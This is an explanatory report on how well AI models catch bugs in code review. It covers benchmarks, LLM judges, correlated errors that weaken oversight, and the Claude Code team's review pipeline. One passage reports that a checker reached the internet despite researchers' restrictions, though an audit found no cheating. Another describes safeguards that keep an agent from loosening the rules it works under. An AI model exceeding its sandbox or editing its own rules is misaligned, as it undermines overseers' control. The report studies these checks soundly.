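Across both kinds of bug, the best score rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July. Much of that gain came with longer reviews. If only the first finding counts, the score rose only from 36.2% to 42.3%. Opus 5 makes almost three times as many comments as Opus 4.6, so a team that switched to it would catch more bugs but have much more to read. CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the additional comments are right.

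The researchers calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows from the benchmark's design, because people caught every bug in one half and none in the other, where Opus 5 caught 64.2%. The combined figure for a real project depends on how thorough its human reviewers are.

On the private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but that difference accounts for only a fifth of the fall. Some of the rest may be due to the models lacking inside knowledge of the company's systems. The models may also have seen the public projects in training, as Opus apparently had seen the Django fixes that Shen and colleagues used.

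The code changes in CRBugBench date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of them. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a checker's recall on a writer model's mistakes.

### What the checkers missed

The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of different factors on the odds that the checker found a bug. The odds were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff, and 1.9 times as high if it was severe. They were lower in large changes and in changes that mixed code, tests and configuration. They were about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix as when it added a feature, perhaps because the checker mainly checked whether the fix worked. The programming language and the size of the repository made no detectable difference.

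Across six leading models, the checker opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the faulty file in 91.9% of reviews and identified the bug in 75%.

They also seldom ran the code. Running code made up 8% of their steps (9.7% for Opus 5 and 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol), compared with 75% for reading and searching. Running code helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that other models missed. When checking a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and discovered that the code found the video's identifier on only two of the nine live-stream pages it tested. At least one checker could therefore reach the internet despite the researchers' restrictions, and might have looked up a later fix, but the researchers' audit of the checkers' steps found no cheating.

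In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. The code comment and the pull request description, neither written to deceive a checker, stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models accepted that it did so.

### What prompts and extra agents add

The researchers tried to improve recall by asking for a more comprehensive review and by using several agents. In most of the multi-agent setups, one agent combined the others' reviews into a single list. The table shows the change in recall within the top five, averaged over both kinds of bug.

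| Model | Change to the review | Recall (percentage points) | Cost compared with a normal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Comprehensive prompt | +5.8 | 1.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Comprehensive prompt | +5.3 | 0.9 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Comprehensive prompt | −0.8 | 1.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A second agent improves the review | +2.2 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Three reviews by the same model, combined | +3.5 | 3.6 times |
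| GPT-5.6 Sol | Three reviews by different models, combined | +2.5 | 3.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Five reviews by the same model, combined | +4.7 | 5.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent delegates to others | +1.2 | 3.6 times |

The prompt was more cost-effective than extra reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, which normally report only a few findings. It did not help Opus 5, which already reports many. Extra reasoning also helped, but GPT-5.6 Luna cost 23 times as much at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, while its recall rose from about 36% to 57%.

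In CRBugBench, combining reviews from different models worked no better than combining reviews from the same model, though the one-point difference is too small to show that mixing does harm. This seems to contradict Song's finding that mixed pairs catch more, but the two experiments counted defects differently. Song counted a defect as caught if either reviewer reported it, while in CRBugBench an agent reduced the reviews to three or four findings and could discard a bug that only one reviewer had noticed. A team that wants the benefit of a different model should probably keep each reviewer's findings until somebody has checked them.

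### CR-Bench-v2

Scores are much lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). They took 174 defects from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, and traced each to the single pull request that introduced it. Claude Opus 4.5 first removed issues that it classified as not preventable by careful review. This could make the test easier, because it also excludes preventable defects that the model misclassified.

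Four models reviewed the pull requests, either in one attempt or by repeatedly criticising and revising their own review. They saw the diff but could not open other files or run code. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. They counted a comment as useful if a judge thought it identified the known defect or made some other valid point. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three judges.

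| Checker | Known defects found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, repeated review | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated review | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, one attempt | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, repeated review | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Developers who judged it by its comments would probably be satisfied and would have no way of noticing the 92% it missed.

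The best score on CR-Bench-v2 is less than half the best score on CRBugBench. Most of the gap seems to come from the newer models tested on CRBugBench and from that benchmark's easier half, the bugs that human reviewers had already caught. GPT-5-mini was tested on both benchmarks, and it found 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that had escaped human review, almost the same as its 33.7% score on CR-Bench-v2. The defects in CR-Bench-v2 had all escaped review too, since they come from issues reported after the code had merged.

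The match could be partly a coincidence. GPT-5-mini had tools in CRBugBench but not in CR-Bench-v2, which should have lowered its CR-Bench-v2 score unless the defects in that benchmark were easier. The scoring also differs. CR-Bench-v2 counts a hit anywhere in the review, while CRBugBench counts hits only in the first five findings.

### Scores for newer models

The best evidence on models released since July 2026 comes from a test on security flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 flaws from nine large projects in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of the flaws, they confirmed which change introduced the flaw by running an input on three versions of the code. The input had to cause the failure after the suspect change, but not before it or after the fix. This is much stronger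 evidence than SZZ alone, though it favours reproducible flaws.

| Checker | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found, so a checker's score can be out of date within months. These percentages aren't comparable with those from CRBugBench, because the flaws, languages and tools are different.

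The product built around the model can matter almost as much as the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall fell by 8.3 points when it ran in OpenAI's Codex Security, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Opus 5.5's recall rose by 7.7 points in a security tool from Anthropic, at about ten times the cost.

All eight models missed 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all eight would have missed only about one flaw in 5,400, so probably none of the 265. As in the N-version experiments, this is partly because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. The four weaker models found only one flaw that the top four had missed.

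### Language models as judges

Two people can describe the same bug in different words, so a program can't match reports to known defects by comparing text. Comparing locations doesn't work either. In 68% of the misses Yang and colleagues studied, the checker had commented on a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. In a nine-line change to curl, all eight models commented on the right file. The code used memory after releasing it, but four of the models reported that it never released the memory, so a developer who followed their advice would have fixed the wrong problem.

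Most benchmarks therefore use a language model as the judge. CRBugBench uses three, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which vote on whether a finding matches the known bug. On 40 reviews, the panel agreed with the researchers' labels at a kappa of 0.89. If matches and non-matches were about equally common, the panel and the researchers disagreed on about two of the 40. The three judges agreed with one another at 0.95.

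Agreement in CR-Bench-v2 looks much worse. Three experienced developers classified 60 comments as identifying the known defect, making another valid point or being noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer as the majority for 71.7% of the comments. Agreement between pairs of developers was also low, ranging from 48% to 75%. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so the corresponding kappas would be lower.

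The three judges put the share of known defects that Gemini Code Assist found between 7.5% and 8.6%, but their estimates of the share of its comments that were useful ranged from 58% to 98%. They probably agreed more closely on defects because whether a comment describes a particular bug is mostly a matter of fact, while whether it is useful is partly a matter of opinion.

The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect on the share of comments rated useful. Under the standard prompt, judges were to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, and GPT-5.4 rated 99.1% of GPT-5.2's one-attempt comments useful. Under a prompt that was meant to be lenient but lacked that instruction, it rated only 35.4% useful. The share of known defects found changed much less, from 31.0% to 23.6%.

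An earlier version of the same benchmark, published in March as *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), led to the opposite conclusion about repeated review. Both versions used the same 174 defects and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. When GPT-5.2 criticised and revised its own review, its share of useful comments fell from 83.6% to 66.1% in the March version but rose from 81.7% to 89.5% in the November version. Recall in the two versions was within a point. A judge's count of known defects is therefore somewhat reliable, but a usefulness score is only a rough comparison between checkers under one judge and one prompt.

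Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because models can share mistakes when judging as well as when reviewing. In the test on security flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports, but they belong to the same family. Checking only their disagreements would miss any errors they shared, so Yang and colleagues checked 25 agreements and 25 disagreements by hand. They confirmed all the agreements and sided with Opus in 21 of the disagreements.

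### Real bugs that count as false alarms

Even a perfect judge can compare a checker's report only with the defects on the list. If the checker finds a real bug that isn't on the list, the report counts as a false alarm under a strict measure of precision.

This had a large effect in the first version of CR-Bench, where precision was between 3% and 5%. GPT-5.2, given one attempt per change, made roughly 1,300 comments on 174 changes that each had one known defect. Even if it had found all 174 defects, its precision would have been about 13%. The later version replaced precision with the usefulness rate.

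*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the reports that match no known bug are real. They took 20 repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Ten models then searched the old versions for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and no model's precision against the list was above 8.1%.

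They then had a panel of models examine a sample of the reports and try to demonstrate each bug by running the code. The panel confirmed 84% of the reports that matched nothing on the list. The researchers checked 180 reports by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict. Most of the checkers' reports were therefore true, even though their measured precision was below 10%.

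The list was short because maintainers take years to fix bugs. From the rate of fixes, Paina and colleagues estimate that the maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in the old versions, depending on the statistical model and on whether one waits five or ten years. A perfect checker that reported exactly those bugs would have a measured precision of between 26% (2,457 of 9,400) and 47% (2,457 of 5,200).

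A real bug may still not be worth reporting. By the same estimates, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that the models reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. The models also concentrated on different kinds of bug from the maintainers. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failure to handle some kind of input that the code was supposed to support made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Precision against a list of fixes understates how many of a checker's reports are real bugs, but it gives some indication of whether the checker finds the bugs that maintainers care about.

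The models' findings overlapped more with one another's than with the maintainers'. Another model found a listed bug 87% of the time when all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had found it, and 5% of the time when none had. As in Song's experiment, a second model helped least where the first had found nothing.

The list itself contained errors, so a checker can lose points for failing to report a bug that didn't exist. The researchers examined 100 of the listed bugs by hand and rejected 12, for example because the bug had appeared only after the start of 2025. A model that checked the same 100 rejected 17, only six of which were among the researchers' 12.

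A tester can estimate precision better by checking a sample of the unmatched reports, preferably by reproducing the faults. *GUITAR-Bench* does this by replaying the agent's steps and inspecting the source code.

### A thousand ordinary changes

Every task in CRBugBench and CR-Bench-v2 contains a defect, but most ordinary changes don't. Suppose a team checks 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective. The checker has a recall of 72%, about the same as Opus 5 in CRBugBench, and it raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound changes. The 10% is invented, because neither benchmark measures how often a checker flags sound changes.

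| | Defective changes | Sound changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reports a defect | 36 | 95 | 131 |
| Checker reports nothing | 14 | 855 | 869 |

The checker catches 36 defective changes and misses 14. Only 36 of its 131 reports are right, a precision of 27%. An approval is still informative, because 1.6% of approved changes are defective, compared with 5% of all changes. But nothing distinguishes the 14 defective changes it approved from the other 855.

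Better recall would raise precision only slightly. At 90% recall, the checker would catch 45 defective changes, and its precision would be 32%. Halving the false alarms to 5% of sound changes, with recall at its original level, would raise precision to 43%. If recall were only 50%, which the results on private repositories make plausible, the checker would miss 25 defects and its precision would be 21%.

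To measure the false-alarm rate, a team needs changes that are very probably sound, such as small ones that have been in use for years without a fix. Someone has to examine the checker's reports on these changes, because some will describe real bugs. Yang and colleagues added the later fix to a faulty change, which gives a useful comparison, but the fixed code may still contain other flaws.

The researchers behind CRBugBench recommend that teams build a test from their own repository's history. The number of known defects determines how precise the result will be. If a checker finds a share *r* of *n* known defects, the 95% margin of error is approximately

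$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With 50 known defects and a measured recall of 72%, the margin of error is 12 points, so the true recall could be from 60% to 84%. That is precise enough to distinguish Opus 5 from Gemini Code Assist, but not from most of its competitors. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 310 known defects.

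## Comparing a checker with reference models

Comparing a checker with a reference model, another language model of known performance, takes much less work than measuring the checker's recall, because nobody has to know where the defects are. But the comparison shows only where the two models differ, so it misses any mistakes they share.

A reference model can provide a baseline on the same code. For example, a checker's recall of 60% is less impressive if a model at a tenth of the price reaches 58%. A reference model can also help find errors, since one of the two models must be wrong wherever their verdicts conflict. And it can help a team notice that its checker has changed, for instance because the vendor has replaced the model sold under the same name.

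### Setting up the comparison

Both models should review the same changes with the same prompt, tools and repository access, because any of these can affect the result as much as the choice of model. The team should also record each model's exact version and settings.

Each model should review every change several times because its findings can vary between runs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had models scan the same code five times for security flaws and compared their reports with those of Snyk Code, a conventional analysis tool. Of the 158 model findings that Snyk Code had also reported, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the models' other findings, only 14% appeared in all five, and about half appeared just once. A team that runs each model once could easily mistake this variation for a difference between models. Comparing runs of the reference model with each other gives a baseline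 for this variation. If two of its runs agree on 93% of verdicts, a checker that agrees with it on 92% is hardly distinguishable from it.

The team then counts how often the two models agree. In this invented example, the models judge 1,000 patches, 400 of them faulty. Each model misjudges 10% of the faulty patches and 10% of the sound ones. The team sees the four totals but not the numbers in brackets.

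| | Reference model reports a defect | Reference model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker reports a defect** | 395 (45 false alarms) | 25 |
| **Checker reports nothing** | 25 | 555 (30 missed defects) |

Two reports on the same patch should count as agreement only if they describe the same defect. Otherwise, two unrelated false alarms will appear in the table as confirmation of each other.

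### Why agreement is not accuracy

The two models in the table agree on 95% of the patches, which seems reassuring. Each is right 90% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the patches and both wrong on 1%, and they would agree on only 82%. The additional agreement comes from shared errors. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one is wrong, so the share of patches on which both are wrong is

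$$w = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}$$

where *e₁* and *e₂* are the two error rates and *d* is the rate of disagreement. Here that gives (10 + 10 − 5)/2 = 7.5%. The reference model disagrees with the checker on only a quarter of the checker's errors. With independent errors, it would disagree on nine-tenths of them. The team can count *d* without knowing any right answers, but it needs them to measure the error rates.

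Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this problem. It corrects for the agreement expected from how often each model reports a defect. Each reports one in 42% of the patches, so they would agree on 0.42² + 0.58², or about 51%, by chance. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.90. If the errors were independent, kappa would be only 0.63. The individual models are equally accurate in both cases, so the pair with the higher kappa is worse at catching mistakes.

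Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is useful when one verdict is much more common than the other. A model and a person separately checked 100 of the bugs in PROBE, the benchmark by Paina and colleagues, and agreed on 83. But both accepted most of the bugs, so they would have agreed on about 75 by chance, and kappa was only about 0.3.

### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four possible answers per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random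 choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned the same misconception, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. The 60% also doesn't carry over directly to code review. If two checkers both give the wrong yes-or-no verdict, they always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. A closer parallel is two checkers giving the same false explanation of a fault.

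Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that separates shared errors from shared success. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies, *a₁* and *a₂*. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is

$$k = \frac{c - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

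where *c* is the observed agreement. The pair in the table scores (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72, and a pair with independent errors scores 0. The full measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), also covers questions with more than two possible answers and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It uses the probabilities that the models give each answer, so a checker that puts the chance of a defect at 51% counts as almost the same as one that puts it at 49%, although their verdicts differ. Calculating the expected agreement requires a set of items with known answers.

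Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. A team that uses a reference model to rank several checkers may therefore favour the one most like the reference.

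There is less evidence on code, but it points the same way. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) had models accept or reject revisions of code. Two Qwen models accepted the same faulty revisions 6 percentage points more often than chance would predict, although the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 13. In Song's experiment with planted defects, two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of the defects that either found, and sessions of different models still shared 37–46%.

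Adding more reference models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth from the average correlation between their errors, *φ*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number only to 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A judgment counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

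Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). The pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Every model failed on 7.9% of the programming tasks that Chen graded by running the code. These models were solving problems, not reviewing code, and newer ones may fail on fewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

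A common precaution is to choose a reference model from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this matters less than accuracy. If two checkers accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of faulty patches, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one test, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two checkers each accept 10% of faulty patches, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of faulty patches that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one checker's miss rate would reduce it to 2.9%. The measured benefit of using a different family was even smaller. The share of false claims that both models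 accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. These tests used simple true-or-false claims and read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, so the exact figures may not apply to code review.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A team could ask both models, in separate sessions, whether a function accepts an empty list and whether it rejects one. If a model answers yes to both questions, one answer must be wrong, and if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses shared errors when each model's answers are wrong but consistent with each other, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

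### Estimating what both models missed

The overlap between two checkers can also provide an estimate of how many defects the code contains. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For code, suppose one checker finds *n₁* defects, another finds *n₂*, and *m* of these are the same. The second checker has found a share *m/n₁* of the first one's defects. If it finds the same share of all defects, the total is

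$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If two checkers each find 20 defects and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 30, so about 10 remain.

Software engineers have tried this with human inspectors for decades. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an early study of 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. It also describes a later study in which researchers put known defects back into four documents so that they could compare the estimates with the true number.

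Song's experiment allows the same comparison for language models, although Song did not make it. Claude found 56 defects and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. The estimated total is therefore 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, but Song had planted 150. Together the models found 85, so a team relying on the estimate would think 17 remained when 65 did.

The estimate is too low because the models tended to find the same defects, and the more alike two checkers are, the further the estimate falls short. Two sessions of Claude give an even worse estimate. Together they found 64 defects, and the estimated total is 71 or 77, depending on which of the later sessions is paired with the first.

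Such dependence can badly affect the method, as an unrelated test shows. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) used two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. The same outages had removed entries from both logs, and the estimated range included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

More elaborate versions of the method account for some defects being harder to find and some checkers being better than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types. These versions need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. No version can count defects that every checker is certain to miss, because those defects don't affect the overlap between the checkers' findings.

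Mistakes in matching the reports also affect the estimate. If a program had failed to match five of Song's 35 shared defects, the estimate would have risen from 102 to 119. False alarms raise it too, especially those that only one checker makes, so someone has to remove them first. When the reports are clean and the checkers come from the same few model families, the result is best read as a rough minimum.

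### Noticing that a checker has changed

When a vendor releases a new version of a checker, the old version is a natural reference model. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that the cases where the two versions agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 50 of 1,000 patches, their accuracy can't differ by more than five percentage points, and the team knows this without checking any verdicts. If experts examine those 50 patches and agree with the new version on 30, it is right about ten more patches than the old one, an improvement of one percentage point.

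In Balachandran's tests on simulated data streams, comparisons that needed human labels took a median of 327 labels when people labelled only disagreements, and 2,906 when they labelled cases at random. The guarantee covers tasks where each case has one right verdict, such as whether a patch passes or fails, but not written reviews that another model scores. It applies only to the difference between the versions, so both could be wrong about many of the 950 patches they agree on.

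A team should also keep one reference model unchanged and run it alongside the checker on the same patches each time. If both scores fall, something in the test has probably changed, such as a tool or a library. If only the checker's score falls, the checker has probably changed. Vendors withdraw old models, so a model that the team can store and run on its own machines is a more dependable reference.

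### When the checker is better than every reference

A new checker may be better than every model available for comparison. When it disagrees with a reference model, it may have made an error or found something the reference model can't detect. Suppose the reference model is right about 80 of 100 patches. A checker that is right about those 80 and ten others will agree with it on 90 patches, because both will give the same wrong verdict on the remaining ten. A perfect checker will agree with it on only 80, so a team that judged the two checkers by agreement would choose the worse one.

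Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens when models give yes-or-no answers, are right wherever the reference is right, and differ only in how many of the reference's errors they avoid. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, but Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges similarly tended to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones.

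*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to address this problem by having judges compare how models solved tasks, not just whether they did. With models from the previous half-year as references, this method predicted newer models' performance on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of a guess based on the old scores. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025. A reference that has worked well for several generations can therefore fail when a new kind of model appears.

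*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers an explanation based on the premise that a judge without the answer has to solve the problem itself, so it can't reliably recognise a solution it could not have found. The argument applies to tasks with a single answer where the judge has no outside evidence, but a bug report can include such evidence. A weak model might never discover that a program crashes on a certain file, but given the file, it can run the program and see the crash.

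Running the code is therefore the best way to settle a disagreement when the new checker reports a bug and the reference model doesn't. In Paina and colleagues' panel, two inexpensive models first tried to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, and two stronger models took over if they disagreed. Running the code helps less when only the reference model reports a bug, because failing to trigger a bug is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Running the code also can't settle a dispute about what the program should do.

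Experts can rule on some of those disputes, but probably not all. In Paina and colleagues' check of 180 reports, either the person or the panel of models reached no conclusion on 49. Expert time is also limited, so teams may want a model to judge most reports and experts to correct for its errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by measuring how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers in a small sample with trusted labels. If the judge accepts a share *A* of all the checker's reports, *t* of the real ones and *f* of the false ones, the share that are real is

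$$r = \frac{A - f}{t - f}$$

For example, if a judge accepts 80% of all reports, 95% of the real ones (*t*) and 30% of the false ones (*f*), then about 77% of the reports are real. The team has to measure *t* and *f* on the new checker's own reports, because a judge may accept one model's false reports more often than another's.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, even the best such correction can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A team that would otherwise need 310 expert labels would still need at least 155, however many verdicts it collected from the judge. In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller.

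A test with planted defects doesn't depend on any reference model's ability, and it can show that a new checker still misses some defects. But if two checkers both find every planted defect, the test can't show how much better one is than the other.

A proof can confirm a checker's verdict that code has no defect of a certain kind. The program that verifies the proof can be far simpler than the model that found it, so this works no matter how much stronger the new system is than its reference models. But the proof only shows that the code meets its specification, so a team that can't judge whether the specification is right still can't tell whether the code is.

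For most teams, it is practical to run the code wherever the models disagree, then give experts the cases that remain. The experts should also examine a random sample of the cases where the models agree, because any errors the models share will be among them. In the example with 1,000 patches, a sample of 100 agreed verdicts would contain about eight mistakes. If the experts found none, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the agreed verdicts were wrong, provided the experts could recognise the mistakes.

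## Relying on model review in daily work

A team that uses a checker model every day has to decide which checks run before it, who acts on its findings and which changes a person still reads. The team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has given the most detailed public account of such decisions. Wang published it in October 2026, when Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code's code.

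### The Claude Code team's process

Checking starts before the pull request is opened. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a tool that flags common mistakes and style violations), and shows the output. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session. Claude has usually reviewed and corrected the change at least once before anyone asks a person to look at it.

When the pull request opens, the team's servers run the linter again, test the program on several platforms and build it. Any failure blocks the merge. Several agents also look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the remaining findings are ranked by severity. A separate pass looks for security faults. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge, whereas the check in the product Anthropic sells never blocks a merge by itself.

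Voting filters out false alarms, but it cannot recover a defect that every bug hunter overlooked, and voters discard a true finding if they misunderstand it. Voting can raise recall only indirectly, by letting the hunters report suspicions they would otherwise leave out.

An automatic classifier then rates how risky the change is, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Some files need a person's approval whatever the rating. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists billing code, the program's automatic updater and the test configuration files.

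Changes then pass through a merge queue, which runs the checks again on the latest version of the shared code, because two changes that work separately can fail when combined. New features start behind a flag, a switch that can turn them off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use them first, and the public gets them gradually. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

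The team has handed over more of code review to models than Anthropic's own product did at launch. In March 2026, Anthropic described approving a pull request as "still a human call".

Anthropic now sells much of this process as Claude Ship. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that its `/ship` command opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the findings it judges valid. The command then watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, conflicts and comments. It won't commit changes to files that set rules for agents, or to files whose names suggest they hold passwords or keys. A person has to commit those changes, which makes it harder for an agent to loosen the rules it works under.

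### What the team's figures can show

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they leave and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because a rise would mean that the human work had only moved from reading code to repairing it.

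From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence against the worst fear that merging faster with less human reading would soon leave the team with many changes to undo.

Users are affected by the number of faults rather than the share of changes that contain one, and the number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by a fifth, for example from 50 in 1,000 changes to 60 in 2,000.

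The figures also can't show that the review process caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group. Claude improved over those months. Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, caught far more bugs in CRBugBench than its predecessors, and a better model writes code that needs fewer reverts under any review process. The changes may also have become smaller or simpler.

Reverts are an incomplete measure of faults too. A team can fix a fault without a revert by turning off a flag or merging a quick repair, so if the team did this more often, the share of changes reverted would fall even if the code were no better. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and changes from September had had only a few weeks to cause trouble when the figures came out.

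A team could get much better evidence by having a person review a random sample of the changes that need no human approval. As with the experts' sample of agreed verdicts, finding no defects in 100 sampled changes would put the share of defective changes below about 3%. The team could also compare later incidents between the sampled changes and the rest, but serious incidents are rare, so this would take a large sample.

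### The objection that every reviewer is Claude

In paddo's view, the process lacks a model from another developer. The bug hunters, voters and security reviewers are all Claude, so even five of them would share any blind spot Claude has.

To support this, paddo went through his review logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026. After Claude reviews code, he has Codex, Grok or Gemini review it too, and Claude then checks their findings. He could match 51 of these later reviews to changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that held up, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

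One serious bug made the program count a refund twice after a request to Stripe, a payment company, timed out. Codex and Grok found this bug separately. Another serious bug let one user read another user's files.

The 51 cases are reviews, not changes, so they don't show that more than half of the changes Claude passes contain a serious bug. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found one. Changes with many faults go through more rounds of review, so the log overrepresents them. Some commits also landed between the two reviews, so Claude could not have caught some of the bugs. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and Claude also judged which findings were real. paddo discloses most of these problems and calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark".

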